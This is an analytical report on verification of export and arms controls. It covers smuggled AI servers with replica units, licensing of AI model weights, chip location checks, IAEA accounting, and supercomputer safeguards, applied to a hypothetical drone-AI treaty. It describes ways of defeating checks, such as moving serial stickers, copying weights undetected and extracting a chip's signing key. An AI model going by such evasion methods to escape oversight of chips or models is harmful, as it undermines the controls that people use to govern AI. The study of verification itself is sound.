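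Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

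If the allegations are true, they show that counting boxes and comparing serial numbers with a shipping list is not enough, because serial-number stickers can be removed with a hair dryer and put on replicas. The replicas did not work, so the official could have exposed them by choosing a few servers and having them switched on. But the servers were kept in storage, which gave the buyer an excuse for leaving them off, and the visit had to be arranged beforehand, which gave the men time to prepare.

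Serial numbers would be even less help in the running case, since a drone keeps its number when a technician changes its AI model.

### What an official could check about exported weights

The United States briefly planned to control the export of AI models themselves. In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mostly about chips that also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted models whose weights had been published, and made exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before enforcement was due to begin, BIS announced under a new administration that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. BIS therefore gained no experience of checking exported weights under the rule.

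The threshold was a poor fit for weapons. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which a language model learns. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^23,

which is about 160 times below the threshold. A general model small enough to fit in a drone would have needed no licence under this control. An official could not have confirmed the figure from the file either, because the weights show how many parameters a model has but not how much data its developer used.

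Suppose BIS revived the control and sent an official to a foreign company that had bought a model. The official could compute the file's hash to confirm that the company had received the right model. The company's records might show what its staff had used it for. But the official would also need to find out whether the company had passed the model on, and a visit would be almost useless for that. A company that sends a server to China no longer has it to show an official, which is why the Super Micro defendants allegedly needed replicas, but a company that sends a copy of a model still has the original.

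The official could look for indirect evidence, such as network logs of a large outgoing transfer. But the company can edit its own logs, and they would not show an employee copying the weights to a portable drive. A pre-license check would be more useful for weights than it is for servers. Before the sale, BIS could check whether the buyer would keep the weights on a few well-guarded machines, and refuse the license if not, instead of trying to find copies afterwards.

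### Using models and chips from abroad

Most customers of the leading American developers never receive the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model that runs on computers the developer controls. Officials have no exported item to inspect, but the developer can record the requests and cut off access, which the seller of a server cannot do after shipping it.

The US government used that power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department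 acted more than a year after BIS had abandoned the Diffusion rule, so it evidently did not need that rule to apply export controls to a model, and it did not need to inspect anything abroad. The same method would not work on a model such as Kimi K3, whose weights are already on other people's computers.

End-use checks on chips can also miss remote use. A Chinese company can rent time on restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. An official who visited the data centre would find every server in place, with genuine serial numbers, and might rate the check favorable, because looking at a computer does not reveal who is using it or for what. American officials had already met this difficulty with supercomputers in the 1990s.

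American export law has generally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that they may still need a licence if they know a cloud company will use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. To enforce such a rule, officials would have to examine customer records as well as hardware. They would face the same trick as in the Super Micro case, in which a company allegedly posed as the final user on behalf of someone else.

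### Chips that report their location

Servers would be much harder to divert if their chips could prove where they were. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for exported AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method that needs no satellite receiver. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply, and the signature shows which chip replied.

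The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and each exchange covers the distance twice. If a reply reaches Singapore after 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. Even if the owner found a way to send signals in a straight line at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not have sent that reply, while one in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, easily could.

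An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. The method therefore suits a buyer who wants to prove that its chips are still in Malaysia. It works less well for finding missing chips, since a chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken or still in its box. BIS would have to treat a missing reply much like an unverified rating and send an official to look. The official could then ask the owner to switch the chip on, a test the alleged replicas would have failed.

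The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it from a chip could install it in another machine in Kuala Lumpur and send the real chip to China. That would be much harder than moving a sticker, but the reward could be high when a single scheme is worth billions of dollars. A location report also doesn't show who is renting the chip or which model it is running.

### End-use checks between rivals

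BIS has leverage because buyers want to keep buying. In the running case, each state builds its own drones and trains its own models, so a state that refuses a visit loses no supplies from its rival. But if both states bought their chips from a third country, that country could make further sales conditional on visits, and it would have its own records of how many chips each state had received. It could check whether the processors in the drones were more powerful than a simple target recogniser needs, but not which file they were running.

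Location reports would not help with the drones, because armed forces hide their drones in wartime and a chip that regularly answered signals from abroad could help an enemy find them. The states might accept the reports for the data centres where they train their models, because those buildings are already visible to satellites.

BIS's treatment of blocked checks would be easier to borrow. BIS can put a company on a list without proving that it broke the rules. It only has to show that an official could not complete the check, and the deadlines start when the host government refuses it. The two states could agree that if one blocks a visit to a drone base for 60 days, every drone at that base counts as carrying a general model. Neither would have to accuse the other of cheating, but the state that wanted the visit would still need some way to make the other care about the result.

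## Nuclear material and dual-use equipment: what the IAEA counts and what it cannot

The IAEA keeps a running total of nuclear material. States that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors measure the material and compare the result with each state's records. The agency has no comparable method for the machines that process the material, or for the tools that make those machines. American officials who check exported servers also have no running total to compare them with.

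### Balancing the books

The operator of a nuclear plant records what comes in and what goes out. At the end of a period, inspectors help measure what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its book inventory is 100 + 50 − 40 = 110 kg. If the measured stock is 107.5 kg, 2.5 kg is unaccounted for.

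Material accountancy works because matter is conserved. Anyone who removes plutonium from a plant leaves it short by the same amount, and accountants can calculate the slow loss from radioactive decay. A thief could invent a shipment to cover the shortfall, but the plant named as the receiver would have no matching receipt.

A balance can even cast doubt on a declaration made years earlier. In March 2022, inspectors measured uranium that Iran had moved from a laboratory to a conversion plant, and the amount did not match what Iran had declared. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that Iran supplied corrected figures in February 2024, which settled the matter for the IAEA, and then withdrew them in October. The corrected figures indicated that Iran had under-reported the laboratory's uranium in 2003–04, nearly two decades before inspectors found the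 mismatch. The American ambassador, Laura Holgate, asked the agency's board whether some uranium metal was still missing, and her question remains unanswered.

### Measurement error and the "significant quantity"

A shortfall does not prove theft. Scales and chemical analyses are slightly inaccurate, and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Suppose the standard error is 1 per cent of each amount in the worked example. If the errors are independent, they combine to

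√(1² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 1.075²) ≈ 1.6 kg.

Even with nothing missing, the plant would show a shortfall of 2.5 kg or more about 6 per cent of the time. If better instruments halved the measurement errors, that would happen only about once in a thousand balances. A 2.5 kg shortfall is therefore stronger evidence of missing material at a plant with smaller measurement errors.

The IAEA judges how large a loss would matter using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. If inspectors at the example plant accept false alarms 5 per cent of the time, they have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of about 5.3 kg or more, which is below the 8 kg significant quantity.

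A large plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, with an overall measurement error of 1 per cent, has a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors using a yearly balance could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kg or more. They therefore draw up balances more often at such plants and add cameras and seals, which can show that someone moved material even when the measurements are too imprecise to reveal a loss.

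Frequent checks also limit how long a thief can work undetected. IAEA guidelines call for monthly verification of highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

### Machines that leave no gap

A gas centrifuge contains a thin-walled spinning tube called a rotor. A workshop can shape metal rotors on a flow-forming machine, which presses metal into tubes and also makes parts for cars and aircraft. An inspector who counts these machines every year cannot tell what they have made, because making rotors does not change the number of machines. An inspector could in principle compare the steel a country acquires with the steel in its products, scrap and stocks, but so many industries buy high-strength steel that nobody keeps such accounts for a whole country.

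Governments therefore try to control such equipment when it is sold. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of 48 exporting states, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and now keeps two lists:

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1978 | 1992 |
| Contents | Nuclear material, and equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use | Goods with both nuclear and other uses |
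| Examples | Centrifuge rotors, reactor vessels | Flow-forming machines, precision machine tools, carbon fibre |
| Main condition of sale | IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country | A licence, if the exporting government is satisfied about the use |
| Must a state with an Additional Protocol report exports to the IAEA? | Yes | No |

The dual-use list came after inspectors in Iraq found how much ordinary industrial equipment had gone into its secret nuclear programme.

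The last row of the table has odd results. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access than its basic safeguards agreements do, and its annex of reportable equipment follows the trigger list as it stood in the 1990s. Under the Protocol, Germany would have to tell the IAEA if a German company sold a foreign buyer one centrifuge rotor, but not if the company sold a flow-forming machine that could make thousands of rotors. The German government would decide whether to license the machine and would be responsible for any later check on it, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security checks American exports.

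The drafters left the dual-use goods out because factories all over the world use precision machine tools, and the IAEA would have received a great many reports about tools used for ordinary purposes such as making car parts.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA mostly inspected what states declared. Iraq ran part of its secret programme at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they found no sign of it in the accounts for Iraq's declared material. In response, states approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997. By June 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

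Under the Protocol, a state must declare each place that makes centrifuge rotors or assembles centrifuges, and describe the scale of the work. It does not have to list its machine tools or account for every rotor.

Inspectors can then ask for complementary access, which covers places beyond their routine inspections. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) gives the notice period as at least 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. At a centrifuge workshop they can look around, take samples and read production and shipping records, but only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. The Protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot count rotors at every workshop each month.

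*IAEA Unveils 2024 Annual Report* (Midgley, 2025) reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities. That total does not separate complementary access from routine inspections and other visits. In Iran, the IAEA has had no complementary access since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol.

To decide where to look, IAEA staff work out the routes by which each state could get material for a bomb, and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, and as long-term if it would take five or more. They check short routes and sensitive materials more often. They mainly use complementary access to look for steps a state might take in undeclared plants. This approach is a version of Nitze's "in time" standard, and it assumes that building a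 secret plant takes months or years.

Inspectors are good at detecting that someone has handled nuclear material at a site. Since 2019, the IAEA has reported finding processed uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. Iran gave an acceptable explanation for one in 2023. The other two are unresolved, and IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has accused Iran of trying to "sanitize" the locations.

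Equipment that has never touched nuclear material is harder for inspectors to detect. Hibbs and Persbo expected that traces of nuclear material would survive a 24-day dispute over access, but thought that Iran could use the time to remove a few unused centrifuges and leave nothing for inspectors to sample. The IAEA also has less legal authority over such equipment. In 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, told its board that this authority was limited "absent some nexus to nuclear material".

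### Tags and cameras in Iraq

Iraq after 1991 is the best example of inspectors monitoring dual-use equipment itself. Security Council resolution 715, adopted in October 1991, approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry. Iraq rejected them for two years. From 1994 the IAEA and a UN commission that covered chemical, biological and missile programs kept inspectors in the country. Iraq had to declare its dual-use machines and the sites that held them. Inspectors tagged important machines, installed cameras and arrived without notice to see what the machines were making.

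Resolution 1051 added a check on imports in March 1996. Both Iraq and the supplier state had to notify the inspectors of any sale of listed dual-use goods. The inspectors could then compare the two notices to find sales that only one side had reported, much as material accountancy matches shipments with receipts. This check could not reveal a smuggled machine that neither side reported, or one that an Iraqi factory had built. UN sanctions also kept Iraqi trade unusually small, so the inspectors never had to process a normal volume of imports.

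The monitoring stopped in December 1998, when inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. Over the next four years, outside estimates of Iraq's programme became less accurate. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes to make centrifuges. Inspectors returned that November, visited the factories and studied the purchase records. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, agreed with him about the tubes and concluded that Iraq had not made a concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

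Monitoring deserves some of the credit for that, but nobody can separate its effect from those of sanctions and bombing. The inspectors' assessment of the tubes is clearer evidence of its value, because they settled what the tubes were for when satellite images and intercepted shipments had not.

The inspectors' tags did not protect equipment in Iraq after the inspectors left. In October 2004 the IAEA told the Security Council that satellite images showed whole buildings dismantled, including some that had held tagged precision machines, and that it did not know where the machines were. The Security Council formally ended the inspectors' mandate in 2007.

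Hibbs and Persbo point out that inspectors could move around Iraq almost freely because it was a defeated country. Neither state in the running case would accept such terms from the other.

### Purchases and workshops under the Iran deal

In the 2015 deal it negotiated with six powers, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, a ban on some computer modelling of nuclear explosions and two checks on equipment, in return for relief from sanctions.

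One check was a procurement channel. For ten years, any state that wanted to sell Iran goods from either supplier list had to submit the sale to a working group of the deal's parties, which recommended whether the Security Council should approve it. The IAEA could visit the place of use for goods on the trigger list, and the exporting state could check dual-use goods. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) covers 13 proposals from three states. The group recommended eight for approval, the sponsors withdrew two, and three were still under review. In the following period, the group recommended against one of those three.

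Importing a listed machine tool outside the channel was itself a breach, so inspectors did not have to prove that Iran meant to make centrifuges with it. But somebody still had to find any smuggled machines, because smugglers would not submit proposals to the channel.

Proposals dwindled after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. By May 2025 the group had met 99 times but had had no proposals under review in the preceding six months, according to the UN Security Council (2025). On 27 September 2025 Britain, France and Germany completed the "snapback" procedure, which restored the older UN sanctions and ended the channel. China, Iran and Russia reject the snapback but hold that the resolution establishing the channel expired that October anyway.

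The other check was on centrifuge production. For 20 years, Iran was to declare its rotors, its bellows (the flexible joints in some rotors) and the main machines for making them, and let inspectors monitor them all. Cameras recorded the workshops and stores continuously, which the IAEA described as going beyond the Additional Protocol. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so inspectors could work out the maximum number of centrifuges Iran had by tracking its rotors.

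That worked from 2016 until February 2021, when Iran stopped this monitoring. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording and Iran stored the recordings, promising to hand them over if the deal was revived. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and Iran removed the four cameras there. Inspectors didn't install replacements until December, and a month later they had to remove those and install cameras in another building because Iran had moved the work. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed all the equipment it used to monitor the deal. It put some cameras back in workshops in 2023, but has had no access to them for verification since February 2021.

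In June 2026 Grossi reported that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning its unbroken record, of Iran's centrifuges and that this "cannot be restored". He used the same words about heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. These materials are conserved just as plutonium is, but that is not enough to keep count of them. Someone also has to measure what enters the stock, and nobody outside Iran has done so for the ore concentrate since 2021.

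### Access in Iran in late 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many unaffected facilities by that November. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped nearly all of these inspections.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). They last inspected it on 12–15 September. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report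 says*).

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear facilities again. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its findings confidential. This is the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state refuses inspection because the findings would help an attacker. But a state that had moved its uranium to a secret plant could give the same explanation, so the refusal does not show whether Iran is guarding against an attack or hiding uranium.

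The agency still has its earlier records of Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could measure the uranium they found and compare it with that estimate. A shortfall would not prove that Iran had hidden any, because bombing may have buried or scattered some of it, but inspectors would know roughly how much to look for. They have no such figure for centrifuges, because Iran could have made any number since 2021, up to the capacity of its workshops.

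### Why no balance can reveal a copied model

Suppose the two states in the running case try to keep accounts for the approved target recogniser. One of them starts the year with 1,000 copies in its drones, installs 200 in new drones and erases 50 from retired ones. Its books record 1,150 copies, and inspectors count 1,150. If a technician has meanwhile copied the file to a private drive, the inspectors' count doesn't reveal it, because copying the file removes nothing from the drones.

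A shortfall would be just as uninformative. If inspectors found 1,149 copies, the missing one might have been deleted and no longer exist, whereas missing plutonium must still be somewhere, even if it is only stuck in a pipe.

The accounts would also omit the model that matters most, a forbidden general model, which a state could download and would not declare. Undeclared uranium is missing from the accounts too, but it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later.

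The states could monitor production instead of stock, as the cameras did at Karaj, by requiring every computer that holds a model to record each copy it makes. A single gap in these records would do more damage than the gap in camera coverage did in Iran. After a camera fails, analysts can estimate how many centrifuges a workshop could have made before the repair. In one day without records, a single one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry about 770 copies of a 14 GB model, and each of those could be copied again.

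### Counting chips instead

AI chips, unlike model weights, can't be copied, so inspectors could account for them with an equation like the one for plutonium. Suppose a state starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000. It should have 115,000 at the end of the year. If inspectors find 114,000 real, working chips, then 1,000 are missing. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted individually and don't leave residue in pipes.

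The reply is right as far as it goes, but inspectors would also need a significant quantity for chips, and that depends on the model. The 7-billion-parameter model in the export example took about 6.3 × 10^23 calculations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, a reasonable figure for a data-centre chip of the early 2020s, the 1,000 missing chips could train that model in

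6.3 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days.

A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the abandoned American export rule, would take the same chips almost eight years, while 100,000 chips could finish it in about a month. Chip accounts accurate to within 1 per cent could therefore reveal preparations for the largest training runs, but they would not stop a state from secretly training a model small enough for a drone. They also would not reveal whether the state had trained such a model on its declared chips.

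The opening figure would also be a problem, because companies have been selling AI chips for years and smugglers have moved some of them. A state could leave thousands of chips out of its first declaration, and later counts would never show them as missing. The IAEA faces the same problem whenever a state first declares its uranium, and in the Iranian laboratory's case the error was not discovered for nearly two decades.

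Proposals for AI chip registers mostly concern very large models, which need enough chips for counting them to be informative. For the promise about drones, checking a cap on each drone's processor and memory would be more useful than counting chips in data centres.

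## Checking what a computer is used for: supercomputer safeguards and the Iran deal's modelling ban

Even after counting every AI chip in a data centre, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. Governments have tried at least twice to police what computers are used for. From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated their controls on supercomputer exports, and buyers had to accept safeguards meant to stop, for example, a foreign weather service from using its forecasting supercomputer to design warheads. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead banned the country from simulating nuclear explosive devices on any computer.

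### What a weapons designer gains from a fast computer

An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction begins. The squeeze has to be very even, and designers can use a computer to predict how the shock wave will travel before they build anything. Supercomputers can also model the forces on a missile from launch to impact, according to *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* by the Wisconsin Project, an American think tank that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons.

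A fast computer is helpful for designing nuclear weapons but not essential. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). In 1998 the US Energy Department concluded that personal computers were adequate for the simple bombs a new nuclear state could make. It also found that the benefit of a faster computer depended even more on having data from real test explosions. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported these findings in *Export Controls* (1998). A supercomputer in a foreign laboratory was therefore much weaker evidence of a weapons programme than a hidden centrifuge would be, and American officials needed to know what its owners ran on it.

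### Guards, audits and approved users

Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that a buyer could hardly obtain or run an early supercomputer in secret, because the machines were large, few in number and dependent on the manufacturer for support.

In June 1991 the White House announced tighter conditions for exports to countries of concern, such as those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and Japan would consult each other before selling these countries any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second. This unit, abbreviated to MTOPS, measures what a computer's processors could do at best, not how fast they solve a real problem. Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists the safeguards:

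- Security staff would monitor the computer constantly.
- Inspectors would examine its programs and audit its activity.
- Certain people could not use it.
- Certain types of program could not run on it.

The safeguards covered different kinds of misuse. Guards could turn away a stranger, but they would let in an approved meteorologist who planned to run a missile calculation overnight. An audit might catch the meteorologist, because the computer would have run for longer than the forecast required.

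The best evidence of how such conditions worked comes from a computer India wanted for predicting the monsoon. American and Indian negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986 after a year of deadlock, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India then settled for a less powerful model than it had requested. Cray Research, the leading American manufacturer, supplied the computer to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996).

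In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the Cray supercomputer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but could not get access. Auerbach wrote in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), that the company Cray cited such reports as proof that the safeguards worked. The reports suggest that the limits on users worked against people who asked openly, but they are not evidence that the audits would have caught an approved user who ran a missile calculation and called it a forecast.

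American control also made the next sale harder. Cray built a second supercomputer, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then Indian engineers had built a supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. The latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy, and the Param sold for about $350,000.

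Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, told Auerbach that India's need to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the American policy. Others who favoured strict controls argued that the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work. Even if they were right, the United States could no longer see what India was computing. It had security staff at the Cray in New Delhi but no rights over the Param, and GAO reports that India would not even let American officials test a Param's speed.

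### Looser conditions in Israel

In November 1994 the United States approved the sale of a Cray supercomputer, rated at 5,225 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to a computing centre shared by Israel's leading universities. A study for the Pentagon had linked several of those universities to nuclear weapons and missile research. Cray's staff could access the computer at any time, but they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. If someone ran a large calculation that looked suspicious, the American government could ask the Israeli government for a copy of it.

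One American official who opposed the sale called these conditions "just a fig leaf". Israel was free to design aircraft on the Cray, and the official argued that experts would find it almost impossible to tell the air-flow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile. Even if they strongly suspected missile work, they could not be sure enough to support a diplomatic protest. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem of distinguishability for weapons, but it applies here to calculations, since an inspector could read every program on the computer and still not know its purpose.

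The Energy Department supported selling the Cray but opposed selling several smaller computers to individual Israeli universities. It reasoned that scientists who wanted to work on a bomb would use a computer in their own building, where they were less likely to be noticed. The government approved the smaller computers anyway.

### How the safeguards lapsed

In October 1995, experts from five American agencies rejected the sale of another Cray, rated at 2,625 MTOPS, because it would go to a secret Israeli military site where nobody could verify its use. Late that year, the government stopped requiring security plans for computers below 7,000 MTOPS. Officials then approved the sale, although Americans still could not enter the site, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

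The government made little use of the safeguards it kept. A licence could still require a buyer to allow inspection of the computer's logs, visits at short notice and remote electronic monitoring. But Commerce Department officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said exporters were ultimately responsible for monitoring the safeguards, but an exporter hoping to sell the same customer another computer has little reason to look for misuse.

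From January 1996, exporters also had to work out for themselves whether a buyer in a country such as China, Russia, India or Israel was civilian or military. Civilian buyers needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, while military buyers needed one above 2,000. Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, sold several computers of about 4,500 MTOPS to a Russian institute that said it would use them for environmental science. The institute was Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory whose own website said it helped design nuclear explosives. American officials learned of the sale in February 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister boasted about it.

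Other computers were found where they should not have been. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to install 16 IBM computers at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. An American review found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which had allegedly bought it through a distributor in Hong Kong. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

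### A visit to every computer

Congress responded with a defence law that took effect on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before they sold a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries of concern. Commerce had to visit every computer above that speed after it arrived, whoever had bought it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year:

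| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| 15 others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Outside China, officials visited about half of the computers. Of the 190 computers in China that they did not visit, 105 had arrived before June 1998, when the Chinese government first agreed to visits. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement required. Commerce thought asking to see either group would be futile.

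The agreement with China was weak in any case. According to *Export Controls*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee (Johnson, 2000), China regarded American requests as non-binding and insisted that one of its own ministries carry out any check. China also allowed no checks more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could wait out that period before misusing it.

During a visit, officials recorded the computer's serial number and location and looked for signs of upgrades. They also asked who could use it remotely and why, and considered whether the security looked too strict for a commercial site. The security check was a sensible indirect test of the computer's purpose, because civilian users such as weather offices do not usually need armed guards. But the officials had no special training in computers, and experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it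 is easy to conceal how a computer is used.

GAO concluded that the visits established where a computer was but not what its owner did with it. End-use checks on AI servers still have this limitation. GAO thought experts could find out more by examining the data on the computer, but that this would be costly and intrusive. The owner of a secret research programme would also have reason to object.

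Commerce reported that all 104 visits had favourable results. A favourable result meant only that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. The total also excluded the most suspicious check, in which officials found signs that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, because Commerce opened an investigation and listed that check as incomplete.

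### The rising threshold

Commerce told GAO that it would soon be impossible to visit every computer, because computers were becoming more powerful and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce had no analysis showing when that would happen and could not name any other check it had missed because of the new visits.

Meanwhile the government kept raising the speed at which its controls applied. The first two figures in the table below are the speeds at which a computer counted as a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

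| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

Between June 1991 and January 2001 the threshold rose from 195 to 85,000, a factor of about 436, which means it doubled about every 13 months on average.

Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the law's original limit of 2,000 had stayed in force, officials would have had to visit the owner of nearly every new American desktop in 50 countries. Commerce was therefore right about the trend, though it had not done the calculation. Congress avoided the problem in 1999 by letting the speed threshold for compulsory visits rise with the threshold for exporters to give notice. Even so, about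 700 visits were overdue in January 2002, some of them to computers that were by then below the threshold.

Old computers remained just as useful for weapons work as the thresholds rose. Studies for the Commerce and Defense departments found that American scientists simulated nuclear blasts on computers of about 10,500 to 21,100 MTOPS. From August 2000, a civilian buyer in China could import a computer faster than these without a licence, unless an American agency objected. Johnson complained that the government had set its limits according to which computers were becoming widely available, without first working out which military calculations it wanted to prevent. The complaint was fair, but a better analysis might not have changed much, because a limit low enough to prevent the simulations would soon have applied to ordinary office computers.

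An owner could also get around any limit by linking several computers that were each below it, as India did with the Param. On paper, 43 computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS add up to 86,000, which is above the 2001 threshold. The connections between the computers would slow them down, but Johnson noted that the necessary components required no export licence and that the operating software was readily available on the internet. In 1998 GAO found no evidence that any country of concern had increased the power of American computers in breach of the rules, though the visits were poorly suited to detecting such upgrades.

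### Section T

The Iran deal avoided the problem of thresholds by banning a type of calculation on any computer. Section T of the deal's first annex, reproduced in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (Albright and Heinonen, 2017), forbids Iran from "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". It also covers three kinds of equipment: detonation systems that set off explosives at many points at once, high-speed cameras and X-ray machines for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives.

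Iran could ask the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, to approve the detonation systems and cameras for non-nuclear work, subject to monitoring. The clause on computer models has no provision for exceptions or monitoring. Unlike many of the deal's limits, Section T has no expiry date.

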